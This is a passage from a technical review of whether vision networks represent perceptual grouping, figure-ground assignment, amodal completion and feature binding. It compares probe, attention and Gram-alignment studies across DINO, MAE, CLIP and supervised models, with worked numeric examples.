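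The evidence on closure remains unsettled. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) write that the degree to which vision networks show closure is actively debated and that the evidence on nearness is mixed.

### When does success on a display show human-like grouping?

A controlled display can show, at minimum, that a network is sensitive to a cue, meaning that its activity changes when the experimenter changes the cue and holds everything else fixed. The continuity index meets this standard, but sensitivity is not enough to show grouping, because a filter that detects curved edges meets it too.

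Grouping is a relation between patches, so changing a cue should affect how the network relates patches whose own content stays the same. This can be tested with Tartaglini and Lepori's blobs. Each interior patch is a single colour, so rotating it leaves it unchanged, but rotating the edge patches breaks up the blob's outline. If two interior patches of one blob then become less similar to each other, relative to patches on the other blob, the outline must have influenced the grouping. The published accuracies combine these pairs with pairs of edge patches, which the rotation does alter.

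Calling the grouping human-like also requires showing that a network weighs the cues as people do. Psychologists have long used grids of dots in which the cues compete. If the rows alternate between black and white, people tend to see rows, but they see columns once the dots within each column are close enough together. An experimenter could find the spacing at which people switch and check whether patch similarity in a frozen network shifts from favoring rows to favoring columns at about the same spacing. None of the studies above measured such a trade-off between nearness and similarity. A match would be stronger evidence than a high score on either cue, for the same reason that matching people's errors on silhouettes is stronger evidence than matching their accuracy.

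Failures need equally careful controls, since a network may fail because of the style of the images. Biscione and Bowers checked that adding a single dot to a noisy background changed every network's activity, so their negative results don't come from a failure to detect the dots. But a network can detect a dot and still process it very differently from how it processes photographs. A better control makes the display just as strange while leaving the cue intact. For fragmented outlines, one could draw the complete outline in the same line style and add the same number of segments elsewhere in the picture. If accuracy stays high on these images and falls only when the outline itself is broken up, the strangeness of the display can't explain the drop.

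Finally, a cue that works in isolation may contribute little when others are available. Tartaglini and Lepori leave open how much continuity matters in natural images, where nearness and similarity usually lead to the same grouping. One could test this by removing their continuity heads and repeating the comparison of same-category pairs at matched displacements on photographs. If this reduced the AUC of the later heads that separate two zebras more than removing random early heads did, continuity would be part of how the network separates real objects.

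## Do networks represent which region is the object and what is hidden behind it?

Grouping divides a picture into regions, but it doesn't determine which are objects and which are background. When people look at a black square on a white page, they see a square lying on a white surface that continues underneath it, although the same picture could also show a white sheet with a square hole. Psychologists call the apparent object the figure, the region behind it the ground, and the choice between them figure-ground assignment. The edge belongs to the figure because it marks where the square ends, not where the page ends.

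Now suppose the black square covers part of a grey disc. The visible grey region is a disc with a bite missing, but people perceive a whole disc that continues behind the square, which is called amodal completion. Peters and Kriegeskorte explain that the hidden part belongs to what people perceive even though they don't see it, and that supplying it takes prior knowledge. Completion depends on figure-ground assignment. The edge between grey and black belongs to the square, so it gives no information about where the disc ends.

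Grouping similar patches doesn't determine which region is the object or what is hidden behind it. If a network represents all black patches alike and all white patches alike, its table of patch similarities has the same two blocks whichever region is in front. Similarity can't supply the hidden part of an object either. In the photograph of the two dogs, the patches where the front dog covers the rear one show only the front dog's coat, so to complete the rear dog, a network has to represent that the rear dog's body continues behind the front one.

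### Probes trained on photographs and tested on artificial shapes

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 frozen transformers with a linear probe, $\sigma(w^\top f + b)$, which gives the probability that a patch with token $f$ belongs to the figure. Scoring patches separately suits this task because belonging to the figure is a property of one patch, unlike sharing an object, which is a relation between patches.

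The researchers trained the probes on photographs with one dominant object each, leaving out patches that contained both object and background. For each network, they chose the layer whose probe did best on other photographs, then applied that probe unchanged to artificial images. On new photographs, the probes classified 95.8% to 98.2% of patches correctly, and probes on untrained networks did much worse.

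But photographs make this task easy. Objects tend to be near the centre, so a rule that used only a patch's position was right 79.8% of the time. A rule that was given the true outlines and chose the figure by area alone reached 92.4%. The researchers therefore kept the outlines and filled the regions with random textures or colours, sometimes splitting the object into two differently filled halves. BEiT-3-L, a large transformer trained on masked images and text, did slightly better on these images than on the photographs. FlexiViT-B, a supervised classifier, fell from 95.8% to 85.8%. The object's usual texture can't explain success on images with random textures, but the area rule still scored 94.4%, and nine of the 25 networks did no better.

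The most informative images isolate one shape cue at a time and make size and position poor guides:

- For surroundedness, a random shape lies entirely inside the other region. It is either small and away from the centre or covers more than half of the image.
- For convexity, a curve divides the image in two, so that one side bulges into the other. The bulging side is small in half of the images and large in the other half.
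- For parallelism, winding stripes of constant width cross the image.
- For symmetry, curved edges divide the image into columns, and only some of the columns have sides that mirror each other.

The table gives the accuracy of the probes trained on photographs, next to the best of four simple rules based on position or area.

| Images | Best simple rule | BEiT-3-L | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | CLIP-L | MAE-L | FlexiViT-B |
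|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.924 | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.958 |
| Random textures | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| Surroundedness | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.931 | 0.787 |
| Convexity | 0.550 | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.640 | 0.685 | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| Parallelism | 0.627 | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| Symmetry | 0.523 | 0.501 | 0.552 | 0.532 | 0.528 | 0.502 | 0.504 |

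Either side of a curve in these images could be in front, so "accuracy" here means how often the probe chooses the region that the cue tends to make people see as in front. Surroundedness has a strong effect in most networks, and this is the best evidence in the study because the shapes are unfamiliar and their textures are random. Convexity has a weaker effect that the simple rules don't explain. Symmetry has almost no effect, though psychologists disagree about how much it matters to people.

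The convexity scores overstate how well the photograph-trained probes transfer to the convexity images. A probe that gave every patch a 50% chance of being figure would have an average loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Only the BEiT-3-L probe had a lower loss on these images, at 0.683. The other 24 probes tended to favour the convex side but made many confident mistakes, perhaps because they were trained on photographs in which the figure is usually obvious.

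### What the gap on parallel stripes means

Only DINOv2-L and BEiT-3-L beat the area rule on the stripes, and only slightly. The researchers then trained new probes on the stripes, and DINOv2-L's accuracy rose from 0.652 to 0.895.

For example, suppose a token has two relevant entries, and only the first separates objects from backgrounds in photographs. The probe trained on photographs therefore uses only the first entry. On the stripe images, that entry averages 0.4 on stripes and −0.4 between them, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right for about 66% of patches. The second entry averages 1.25 on stripes and −1.25 between them, with the same standard deviation, so a probe that learns to use it is right for about 89%.

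DINOv2-L's tokens therefore contain plenty of information that distinguishes a stripe from the space beside it, but most of that information lies outside the direction that marks figures in photographs. The higher score doesn't show that the network represents stripes as figures, because the researchers' labels defined the stripes as figure. If they had labelled the spaces as figure instead, the probe would have reversed its weights and scored the same 0.895. Only the photograph-trained probe learned what counts as figure independently of those labels, and its predictions favoured the stripes for 65% of patches.

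Convexity and symmetry show similar gaps. Direct training raised DINOv2-L's score from 0.677 to 0.944 on convexity and from 0.552 to 0.818 on symmetry, but only from 0.961 to 0.992 on surroundedness. Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer. The researchers chose layers using photographs, where figure information usually peaks near the middle of the network, but in some networks later layers favoured convex regions and stripes more strongly.

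Even with better probes, this result wouldn't show whether a network separates one object from another. Both dogs in the photograph are figure, so a network could mark every dog patch as figure and still merge the two animals. The study also leaves out patches that contain an edge, so it shows which region the network treats as the object but doesn't test how the network represents that region's edge. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't test whether the networks use this information.

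### Filling in the notch of a dart

Arnold and Gröbner looked for the parts of a network that favour convex shapes. They studied BEiT, a transformer whose pretraining resembles MAE's, except that it predicts a visual token for each masked patch instead of the patch's pixels. The tokens come from a fixed codebook, and each represents a kind of patch content. Arnold and Gröbner can therefore test the network by checking which token it chooses, without training a readout.

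One experiment used 10,000 generated images of black darts, which are triangles with a notch cut into one side. The darts varied in position, size, orientation and angles. BEiT filled in masked patches that covered the notch. Black patches would complete a solid triangle, which is convex, while white patches would preserve the notch. BEiT usually completed the triangle.

To find out which components were responsible, they used the residual stream. Because every component adds its output to this sum, the final score for each codebook entry is, to a good approximation, a sum of separate contributions. For a component $c$ with output $o_c$ and a codebook matrix $W$, they calculated

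$$\text{attribution}(c) = \left(o_c^\top W\right)_{\text{figure}} - \left(o_c^\top W\right)_{\text{ground}}$$

where "figure" refers to the entries for black content and "ground" to those for white. If a head adds 0.8 to the score for black and 0.3 to the score for white, its attribution is +0.5 and it favours the triangle.

The median attribution of the residual stream stayed near zero until the last layer, where it shifted towards the triangle but also varied much more between images. Head 9 in the first layer (L0H9) consistently contributed a little towards convexity. Some later heads also contributed towards convexity, while others, including L9H6, favoured the notch. Arnold and Gröbner propose that L0H9 introduces a weak bias that influences the outcome of the competition between later heads.

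Arnold and Gröbner tested this by multiplying the head's output by a factor $\alpha$ and using Jensen-Shannon similarity to compare BEiT's predicted probabilities for the notch with two ideal completions, a triangle and a dart. The predictions were closer to the triangle at the normal value of 1 but closer to the dart at 0.3, where the network drew the notch in the example shown. The effect is therefore large enough to reverse the overall preference. They did not count changed completions because visual tokens, unlike words, have no stable meaning, so there is no figure for how many of the 10,000 darts changed.

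The experiment shows that this head influences the completion, but it's less clear that the head represents convexity. The notch has black on two sides and white on only one, so a network that filled gaps with the most common nearby colour would also complete the triangle. L0H9 is in the first layer, so it receives patches whose information hasn't yet been combined. It can pass on a weighted average of their contents, which is enough to indicate a lot of black nearby but hardly enough to work out whether an outline is convex. Turning the head down might just deprive the masked patches of information about their surroundings. Arnold and Gröbner tried several heads but present the result for this one, so it's hard to judge whether turning down another early head would have had the same effect.

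The timing also seems to conflict with the finding in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* that figure-ground information usually peaks in middle layers, but the methods can explain the difference. A probe learns whatever direction carries the information at its layer, while attribution applies the final codebook to every layer. A middle layer could therefore distinguish figure from ground in a form that the final codebook can't decode into black or white. Arnold and Gröbner suggest that the bias builds up gradually before the visible shift. They studied one network on artificial shapes and acknowledge that other networks may work differently.

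### Units that respond to the owner of an edge

Neuroscientists have a more direct test of which region an edge belongs to. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond differently to an edge depending on which side the object is on, even when the image within their small receptive fields is identical. Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, looked for units that do this in PredNet, a recurrent convolutional network trained to predict the next frame of videos filmed from cars.

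They showed the network a square on one side or the other of a central edge, and examined only units whose receptive field covered that edge and none of the square's other edges. They also swapped the colours, so a unit couldn't succeed just by responding to a dark region on the left. In the prediction-error modules of three of the four layers, 20% to 40% of these units signalled which side the square was on, compared with 5% expected by chance. The signal persisted for several steps after the rest of the square disappeared, as it does in monkeys.

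Removing these units harmed PredNet's predictions for moving squares more than removing the same number of other units, which is evidence that the network uses them. For natural videos, Ye and colleagues found this difference in only one module. PredNet's training included no labels for where the objects were, so its border signals count as structure that exists before any readout. Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, instead used labels to train three convolutional networks to identify which of two overlapping rectangles owned the shared border. Accuracy depended heavily on the junctions where the outlines met. Networks trained on outlines were near chance on filled rectangles, so even direct training didn't always produce a general ability to identify which shape is in front.

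The experiment used on PredNet would also work on a frozen transformer. An experimenter could keep the patch containing the edge identical, move the square from one side of the edge to the other, and check whether the patch's token changes consistently across colours and positions.

### Does a partly hidden disc resemble a whole one?

Tests of amodal completion in networks began with comparisons of whole images. If people are looking for a square that covers part of a disc, they find it slowly among squares that sit beside whole discs, because the two arrangements look alike to them. They find an equally large change in the flat shapes much faster. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned this into an index:

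$$\text{occlusion index} = \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_2 + d_1}$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance between a network's activity for the covered and uncovered versions, and $d_2$ is the distance for the flat control. With $d_1 = 6$ and $d_2 = 4$, the index is −0.2. People have a positive index, because the covered and uncovered discs seem similar to them. VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, had a negative index in every layer, although the index rose towards zero with depth. A second test compared a square in front of a disc with a disc in front of a square, which people also find similar, and gave the same result. Jacob and colleagues found neither effect in any of the five trained networks they examined.

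*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 30 psychological experiments for networks, includes a newer version of the test. The test uses three kinds of display: a shape partly hidden behind another, the same shapes apart, and a shape with a notch in place of the covered part and nothing in front of it. If a network completes the hidden shape, it should represent the separate shapes as more similar to the covered version than to the notched one. Most of the 15 networks showed this pattern to some extent.

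The two studies applied different standards, which could explain much of the disagreement. Jacob and colleagues counted an effect only if it appeared in the last layer. Biscione and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect in their main results. They warn that choosing a layer this way is uninformative, that some of the apparent matches with people do not hold across layers, and that even the largest effects don't amount to human-like perception. The newer networks are also more varied, and several were trained on far more images, so a real improvement is possible.

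Both tests compare one description of the whole image with another, so neither can show where a network represents the hidden part. The description of a partly covered disc may resemble that of a whole disc because the network recognises a disc from its visible outline, without representing anything behind the square.

Biscione and colleagues describe tests of models that combine vision with language on many of the same experiments. The models recognised silhouettes and dotted drawings fairly well but fell short of people on many simpler perceptual tasks. Because these models answer in words, a wrong answer could mean either that the vision network lost the information or that the language model failed to use it.

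### What the tokens behind an occluder contain

A transformer has a token for every patch of the hidden area, so researchers can compare each token with the one the same patch would have if nothing covered it. *PhiJEPA* (2026) reports this comparison for 300 frames of PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Without any attempt at completion, the cosine similarity between the two tokens ranged from 0.36 to 0.86, depending on the encoder and the condition. A high value alone isn't evidence of completion, because tokens from the same scene are already similar.

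A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can do better with its predictor, a second network trained during pretraining to predict the tokens of masked patches from the visible ones. For every JEPA encoder tested, its own predictor came closer to the tokens of the unobstructed scene than any other method did, including filling in the pixels with MAE first. The predictors had trained only on ImageNet. However, the method must be given the locations of the hidden patches, which a person looking at the disc works out from the picture. Recovering a hidden object was also difficult. With the task object covered, the best completion for DINOv2-B retrieved a matching state of the scene 44% of the time, and the best for a simple JEPA encoder did so only 16% of the time.

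Filling in missing tokens may not depend much on the encoder. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) took a frozen predictor from one network and connected it to CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 or MAE through a single linear map, fitted on 500 pairs of unmasked images. The predictor improved classification of masked images for all four, and helped more when more of the image was missing. This suggests that the visible tokens of quite different networks carry similar information about what is missing. But the score measures whether a classifier can name the category, so a predictor that recognised a dog from its head and filled the gap with typical dog tokens would do well without representing the hidden outline. People, by contrast, sometimes complete a shape by smoothness or symmetry even when the result conflicts with what they know about the object, according to *How does the primate brain combine generative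 and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024).

*OccJEPA* (2026) identifies a deeper difference between filling in masks and amodal completion. During pretraining, the correct answer for a masked patch is whatever the image shows there. If the mask falls where one dog covers another, the network has to predict the front dog, whereas amodal completion requires it to predict the hidden part of the rear dog. Success at the pretraining task is therefore a good start for amodal completion, but it doesn't show that the network can do it.

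A fairer test would use an occluder of one plain colour and compare two of its patches that are equally far from the visible part of the disc, only one of which lies where the disc would continue. If that patch's token contains more information about the disc, distance can't explain the difference, so the network must have represented something about the disc's hidden extent.

Success at drawing hidden outlines doesn't settle whether networks represent what is hidden, because the systems that do this learn from examples of complete shapes. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) reconstructs damaged leaf fossils. When the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only the decoder, it drew a smooth, roughly elliptical shape around the specimen and missed the form of the leaf. They interpret the ellipse as a sign that the pretrained network already represents objects well enough to extend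 them beyond their visible parts. But the decoder could have learned that leaves usually extend some way beyond the visible part, and drawn the same ellipse from that part's position and size. The system drew realistic leaves only after the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained network and also trained the system to predict the leaf's veins.

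## Which kinds of training produce object-level structure?

Networks with the same architecture can score very differently on the same test. A trained readout answered 91.9% of the two-dot trials correctly using tokens from DINOv3's ViT-Base, but the same kind of readout got only about 71% using tokens from a ViT-Base trained to name categories. The training objective is an obvious possible cause, but published networks also differ in size and in how many images they trained on, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Only a few studies have changed the training itself.

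### Rankings from five measures

| Study | Measure | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy of the same-object probe (always answering "different" gives 72.6%) | Best layer of each network | DINOv2 86.7–90.2%, supervised 84.2%, CLIP 82.9%, MAE 76.3% |
| Adeli and colleagues | Accuracy of a trained readout on two-dot trials (guessing gives 50%) | Last layer | Transformers: DINOv3 91.9%, DINOv2 89.0%, MAE 80.7%, DINO 76.5%, supervised 70.6–72.2%. ConvNeXt: distilled from DINOv3 86.7%, supervised 60.0–67.4% |
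| Singal | AUC of the same-object probe | One layer per network | CLIP 0.85, MAE 0.54 |
| *Objects as Addresses* | AUC of token similarity, same-category pairs at matched displacements | Layer chosen on other photographs | CLIP 0.627, MAE 0.621, DINOv3 0.605, supervised 0.596, DINO 0.593, DINOv2 0.563 |
| *Objects as Addresses* | AUC of the best query, key or attention measure, same pairs | Head chosen on other photographs | MAE 0.812, DINOv3 0.810, DINOv2 0.795, CLIP 0.779, supervised 0.648, DINO 0.644 |

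(ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design, and the distilled version learned to imitate a DINOv3 transformer.)

The ranking of training methods depends on which of the five measures is used. DINOv2 scores well with a trained readout or inside attention heads, but has the lowest score here on plain token similarity. MAE scores lowest with the same-object probes and highest among attention heads.

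Adeli and colleagues conclude that the training objective mattered more than the architecture in their set of networks, though they note that they couldn't fully separate the two. But among the networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection, the architecture made about as much difference as the objective. MAE beat the supervised transformer by 10.1 points and DINO beat it by 5.9, while the supervised transformer beat the supervised ConvNeXt by 10.6.

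DINOv3's lead of about 20 points over the supervised transformers is therefore partly due to other differences, including far more training images. But more images don't help every objective equally. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection, raised the supervised transformer's score by only 1.6 points.

### Why an objective might reward grouping

Each training objective could make grouping useful for a different reason. The reasons below for DINO, CLIP and supervised training come from Li and colleagues, and the others follow from what each task requires.

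| Objective | Why grouping might help | Test in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Matching two views (DINO) | Two crops often show different parts of one object, so features of the whole object persist across them | Indirect: shuffling the binding part of the tokens raised the loss by 9% |
| Matching the teacher's output for hidden patches (part of DINOv2 and DINOv3) | Visible patches of the same object are good clues to a hidden one | Direct: training with and without the task |
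| Filling in pixels (MAE) | Visible patches of the same surface supply the missing colour and texture | None |
| Matching captions (CLIP) | A phrase such as "the red car" refers to all of the car's patches at once | None |
| Naming categories (supervised) | The label usually describes the main object, so separating it from the background helps | None |
| Matching another network's patch similarities (Gram alignment) | The loss rewards the right relations between patches directly | Direct: fine-tuning, with a control |

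Most of these reasons explain why a network would separate a dog from the grass, but they are much less convincing for two dogs. A network can predict the label "dog" without distinguishing the animals, and DINO's objective may even discourage the distinction. If one crop shows the front dog and the other shows the rear dog, the loss falls when the network produces the same output for both. The loss acts on the class token, so the patch tokens can still differ between the dogs, but the loss doesn't require them to.

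MAE has to predict the actual pixels. If the dogs in an image have slightly different coats, the network predicts a hidden square better when it represents which dog the square belongs to. This fits the scores inside attention heads, where MAE reaches 0.812 and DINO 0.644. But this explanation came after the results, and the history of one of these comparisons shows that such explanations are worth little without a test.

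### How the labels on three results changed

The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, posted in October 2025, reported an accuracy of 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the supervised network. Li and colleagues wrote in its abstract that object binding emerges reliably in DINO, MAE and CLIP but is markedly weaker in supervised networks. The published paper and the revised preprint of January 2026 contain the same three rows of numbers under different model names, and Li and colleagues now describe MAE as the model in which object binding is weak.

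| Accuracy | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| 84.2% | CLIP | Supervised |
| 82.9% | MAE | CLIP |
| 76.3% | Supervised | MAE |

New experiments would almost certainly have changed some of the digits. The most likely explanation is that someone matched names to the wrong results in the first version and the later version corrects the mistake. Li and colleagues do not explain the change in the revised paper or in the comments posted with it.

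The explanations for each objective also changed. The current version argues that category labels provide useful signals about object identity, and it doesn't explain MAE's low score. Parts of the earlier account remain. The conclusion still says that comparisons with supervised models show binding to be acquired, which made more sense when the supervised network was the one that scored poorly. An appendix also reports 84.8% for CLIP, which is closer to its old figure than to its new one, but that experiment used a coarser grid of patches, so the result needn't match either.

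The published labels are the ones to use, and *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* supports them on MAE, though its probe barely beat chance. But MAE scored 8.5 to 10.1 points above the supervised transformers in the two-dot results, and 7.9 points below them in Li and colleagues' results with the corrected labels. The two studies didn't conflict in the first version, before the labels were corrected.

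### Layer, readout or measure?

The results for supervised networks could conflict because the two studies used different layers. Li and colleagues report results from each network's best layer, which was about layer 9 of 24 for the supervised ViT-Large. Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, where a classifier may have discarded much of the information that distinguishes one object from another.

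The same explanation doesn't work for MAE. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023) found that early layers matter most in networks trained to fill in masked images, while later layers matter most in networks trained to match views. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' probe did best on MAE at about layer 3. But Li and colleagues tried every layer and got at most 76.3%, whereas Adeli and colleagues got 80.7% from the last layer alone. *Objects as Addresses* also found that the heads that best separate individuals in MAE are in its last layers. A poor choice of layer could explain Singal's result, since he tested only one.

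The results differ partly because the studies score their readouts differently. In Li and colleagues' test, 27.4% of pairs share an object. Suppose a pair's tokens contain evidence that doubles the odds of "same object". The odds rise from 0.38 to 0.75, a probability of 43%, so the best answer is still "different" and the evidence doesn't improve accuracy. In the two-dot test, half of the trials are same-object trials, so the same evidence gives a probability of 67% and changes the answer. A weak signal can therefore have almost no effect on the first score but a clear effect on the second. However, Singal's AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so this can't explain why his probe scored only 0.54.

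That leaves the readout itself. Adeli and colleagues trained a small neural network on the two tokens, while Li and colleagues and Singal used probes that multiply the tokens together. Multiplying isn't a fatal restriction, because Geusen and Konukoglu's quadratic probe did as well on a masked autoencoder as on DINOv2, although their autoencoder had trained on COCO. The details of probe training may matter more. Li and colleagues' probe applies its learned matrix $W_1$ to both tokens. If one network's tokens are ten times smaller than another's, $W_1$ has to be ten times larger to produce the same score:

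$$(10\,W_1 \cdot \tfrac{x}{10})^\top S\,(10\,W_1 \cdot \tfrac{y}{10}) = (W_1 x)^\top S\,(W_1 y)$$

Li and colleagues trained every probe with the same learning rate and the same number of passes, so training might have ended before a probe that needed much larger weights could reach them. Rescaling every network's tokens to the same range before training the probes would test this.

Network size could also be the cause. Both low scores come from a ViT-Large, while the results from Adeli and colleagues and from the attention heads come from a ViT-Base. Separating these explanations would require running both readouts on the same MAE networks, at every layer and on the same pairs.

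Masked autoencoders (MAEs) appear to have a good deal of object-level structure, in a form that some readouts miss. Kaiming He and colleagues found something similar in their original tests, where MAE pretraining led to better object detection and segmentation than supervised pretraining after fine-tuning on those tasks.

The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking within the DINO family. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) applied TokenCut, the method for separating an object from its background, to last-layer keys and found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 did far worse than the original DINO. The paper traces the problem to a small set of directions that hold most of the variation in the features. These directions dominate the similarities between keys and hide object information that the newer networks do contain. Scaling them down raised the overlap between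 DINOv2-Base's masks and the true ones from 43.7% to 71.1% on one set of videos and closed most of the gap with DINO.

Adeli and colleagues' affinity maps also use plain cosine similarity, and the newer networks do better on them. The maps compare tokens instead of keys and start from a patch known to lie on the object, whereas TokenCut has to find the object first.

### Training with and without hidden patches

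A comparison that changes only the objective avoids most of these problems. DINOv2 differs from DINO partly in its hidden-patch task, which comes from an earlier method, iBOT. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of four sizes on ImageNet, once with this task and once without, keeping the other settings the same within each size.

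For each hidden patch, the teacher sees the full crop and produces a distribution $q$ over a set of learned outputs. The student sees the crop with patches missing and produces its own distribution $p$. The loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

This loss rewards the student for inferring what belongs in the gap only insofar as that helps it match the teacher's output. Suppose the teacher gives the shoulders of both dogs the distribution (0.9, 0.1). The student's loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when it predicts the same distribution for both. If it predicts (0.8, 0.2) for the rear dog, the loss on that patch rises to 0.36. When the teacher doesn't distinguish the dogs, any distinction that shows up in the student's predictions raises the loss.

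The results fit this account for small networks but not for large ones. Training with the task improved classification, segmentation and detection at every network size. Weng and colleagues also tested tracking, using patch similarity to carry object masks from one video frame to the next. The task lowered tracking scores for the two smaller networks, ViT-Small and ViT-Base, and slightly raised them for ViT-Large and ViT-Huge. In example videos, the ViT-Base trained with the task was more likely than the one trained without it to swap the masks of two overlapping dogs, and it recovered less well after an object had been hidden. Both problems were milder in ViT-Large.

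A test without object labels gave the same pattern. Weng and colleagues cropped part of an image, enlarged it, and checked whether each patch in the crop was most similar to a patch from the corresponding part of the original. The hidden-patch task made these matches less accurate in the smaller networks and preserved or improved their accuracy in the larger ones. The test measures whether tokens from different places stay distinguishable. A network needs this to tell two dogs apart, but it isn't enough by itself.

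Because the training was matched, this is better evidence about cause than any ranking of published networks. It also shows that whether an objective produces object-level structure may depend on the network, since the same task can make individual objects harder to tell apart in a ViT-Base and easier to tell apart in a ViT-Large. However, the mask swaps are only examples, and the tracking score also depends on how well patches match across time.

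### Copying the patch similarities of DINOv3

Adeli and colleagues carried out the strongest test of whether relations between patches matter. They took two transformers and two ConvNeXts that had learned to name categories, and trained each one further with two goals. One was to keep classifying ImageNet photographs, and the other was to reproduce DINOv3's Gram matrix for the same image:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{10}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij} - G^{*}_{ij}\right)^2$$

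Here $N$ is the number of patches, $G_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between patches $i$ and $j$ in the network being trained, and $G^{*}_{ij}$ is their similarity in DINOv3. Suppose there are three patches, covering the front dog's ear, its shoulder and the rear dog's shoulder. DINOv3 gives 0.9 for the two patches on the front dog and 0.3 for each pair with one patch on each dog, while the supervised network gives 0.7 for all three pairs. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. Each appears twice in the table, so the average over its nine entries is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.8. Rotating all the tokens together would change every token but leave the penalty the same.

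Extra training with the Gram penalty raised accuracy on the two-dot trials by about 8 to 18 points, depending on the network, and the transformers gained more than the ConvNeXts. It also raised the affinity AUC close to the values of the DINO networks. Adeli and colleagues used only ImageNet for this training, so the improvement carried over to the COCO photographs of the two-dot task. Better classification can't explain the improvement, because networks given the same extra training without the penalty classified ImageNet equally well.

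As a control, Adeli and colleagues trained both transformers to imitate DINOv3's class token instead of its patch similarities. The table gives each network's score for predicting human response times, as a share of the noise ceiling.

| Supervised transformer | Before | After imitating the class token | After matching the Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

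The control therefore rules out the idea that imitating DINOv3 in any way would help, but not the idea that imitating its patch tokens in any way would. In the Gram experiment, Adeli and colleagues changed only the last block of each network. If they did the same in the control, the loss never acted directly on the final patch tokens, which could change only because they share weights with the class token. They also report the control only for response times, not for grouping accuracy. A stricter control would copy DINOv3's patch tokens one by one, or match a Gram matrix that depends only on the distance between patches.

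When only the last block is trained, it can apply attention once more and further process each token, but it can't recover information that the earlier blocks have lost. The supervised transformers must therefore already have contained much of what they needed to group patches, in a form that their original last block didn't make available. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the supervised network's best layer lies well before the end. Category training may produce more object-level structure than last-layer scores suggest, but obscure it in the later layers.

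The experiment also shows that the transformer architecture doesn't determine the result, since the same ViT-Base design scores very differently after a change to one block. Convolutional networks can acquire the structure too. The ConvNeXt distilled from DINOv3 reached 86.7%, at least 19 points more than the supervised ConvNeXts. Architecture still seems to affect how easily a network acquires the structure, since the ConvNeXts gained less under the Gram penalty.

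These experiments show that object-level structure can pass from one network to another through patch similarities, and that both architectures can represent it. DINOv3's Gram matrix already reflects which patches share an object, so a network that learns to reproduce it gets this structure from its teacher. The distilled ConvNeXt also learned from a teacher that already had the structure. The experiments therefore can't show which part of DINOv3's own training created it.

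Adeli and colleagues connect their result on Gram alignment to Gram anchoring in DINOv3. The two methods use nearly the same loss, but alignment takes its target from a better network, while anchoring takes it from an earlier snapshot of the same network. Anchoring therefore mainly preserves relations that training has already produced.

The choice of snapshot also matters. Weng and colleagues compared anchors taken from networks trained with and without the hidden-patch task. In ViT-Base, the anchor from the network trained without the task made patches much easier to match to their correct locations. In ViT-Large, this kind of anchor made colour and texture easier to decode from deep layers but didn't consistently improve the matching. Anchoring can't be the main source of the structure in the DINO family, because DINOv2, which doesn't use it, reached 89.0% on the two-dot trials, only 2.9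 points less than DINOv3.

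## Do networks keep each object's features together, and can a readout recover them?

One picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a red circle and a blue square. Both contain the same features, so telling them apart requires feature binding, which means representing which colour belongs to which shape. If the two pictures are equally likely, a list of features carries 0 bits of information about which one the network received, while a representation that binds colour to shape carries 1 bit.

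*Formalizing the Binding Problem* extends this measure to scenes with many objects. It writes the feature code $F$ and the object code $O$ as lists of ones and zeros, with an entry in $F$ for each possible feature and one in $O$ for each possible combination. With the features in the order red, blue, square, circle, both pictures have $F = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. With the combinations in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the first picture has $O = (1, 0, 0, 1)$ and the second has $O = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. The measure covers binding but not individuation, because the object code has only one entry for "red square" and so doesn't record whether a scene contains one red square or two.

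Binding information is the amount by which a representation $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the object code:

$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty in bits before seeing $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. Features alone can produce some of this reduction. Suppose two more pictures use green and yellow in place of red and blue, and all four are equally likely, so that $H(O)$ is 2 bits. A network that only lists features can identify the pair of colours, which gives it 1 bit of binding information without any binding. The conditional measure subtracts that bit:

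$$I(O; Z \mid F) = I(O; Z) - I(F; Z)$$

The feature list now scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and a network that binds features scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The subtraction works because the object code determines the feature code, so all information about $F$ is also information about $O$.

### From a probe's loss to bits

Nobody can compute $H(O \mid Z)$ directly for a token of 1,024 numbers. The researchers instead trained a probe that gives a probability $q(o \mid z)$ to each object code, and measured its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct code:

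$$\text{loss} = H(O \mid Z) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

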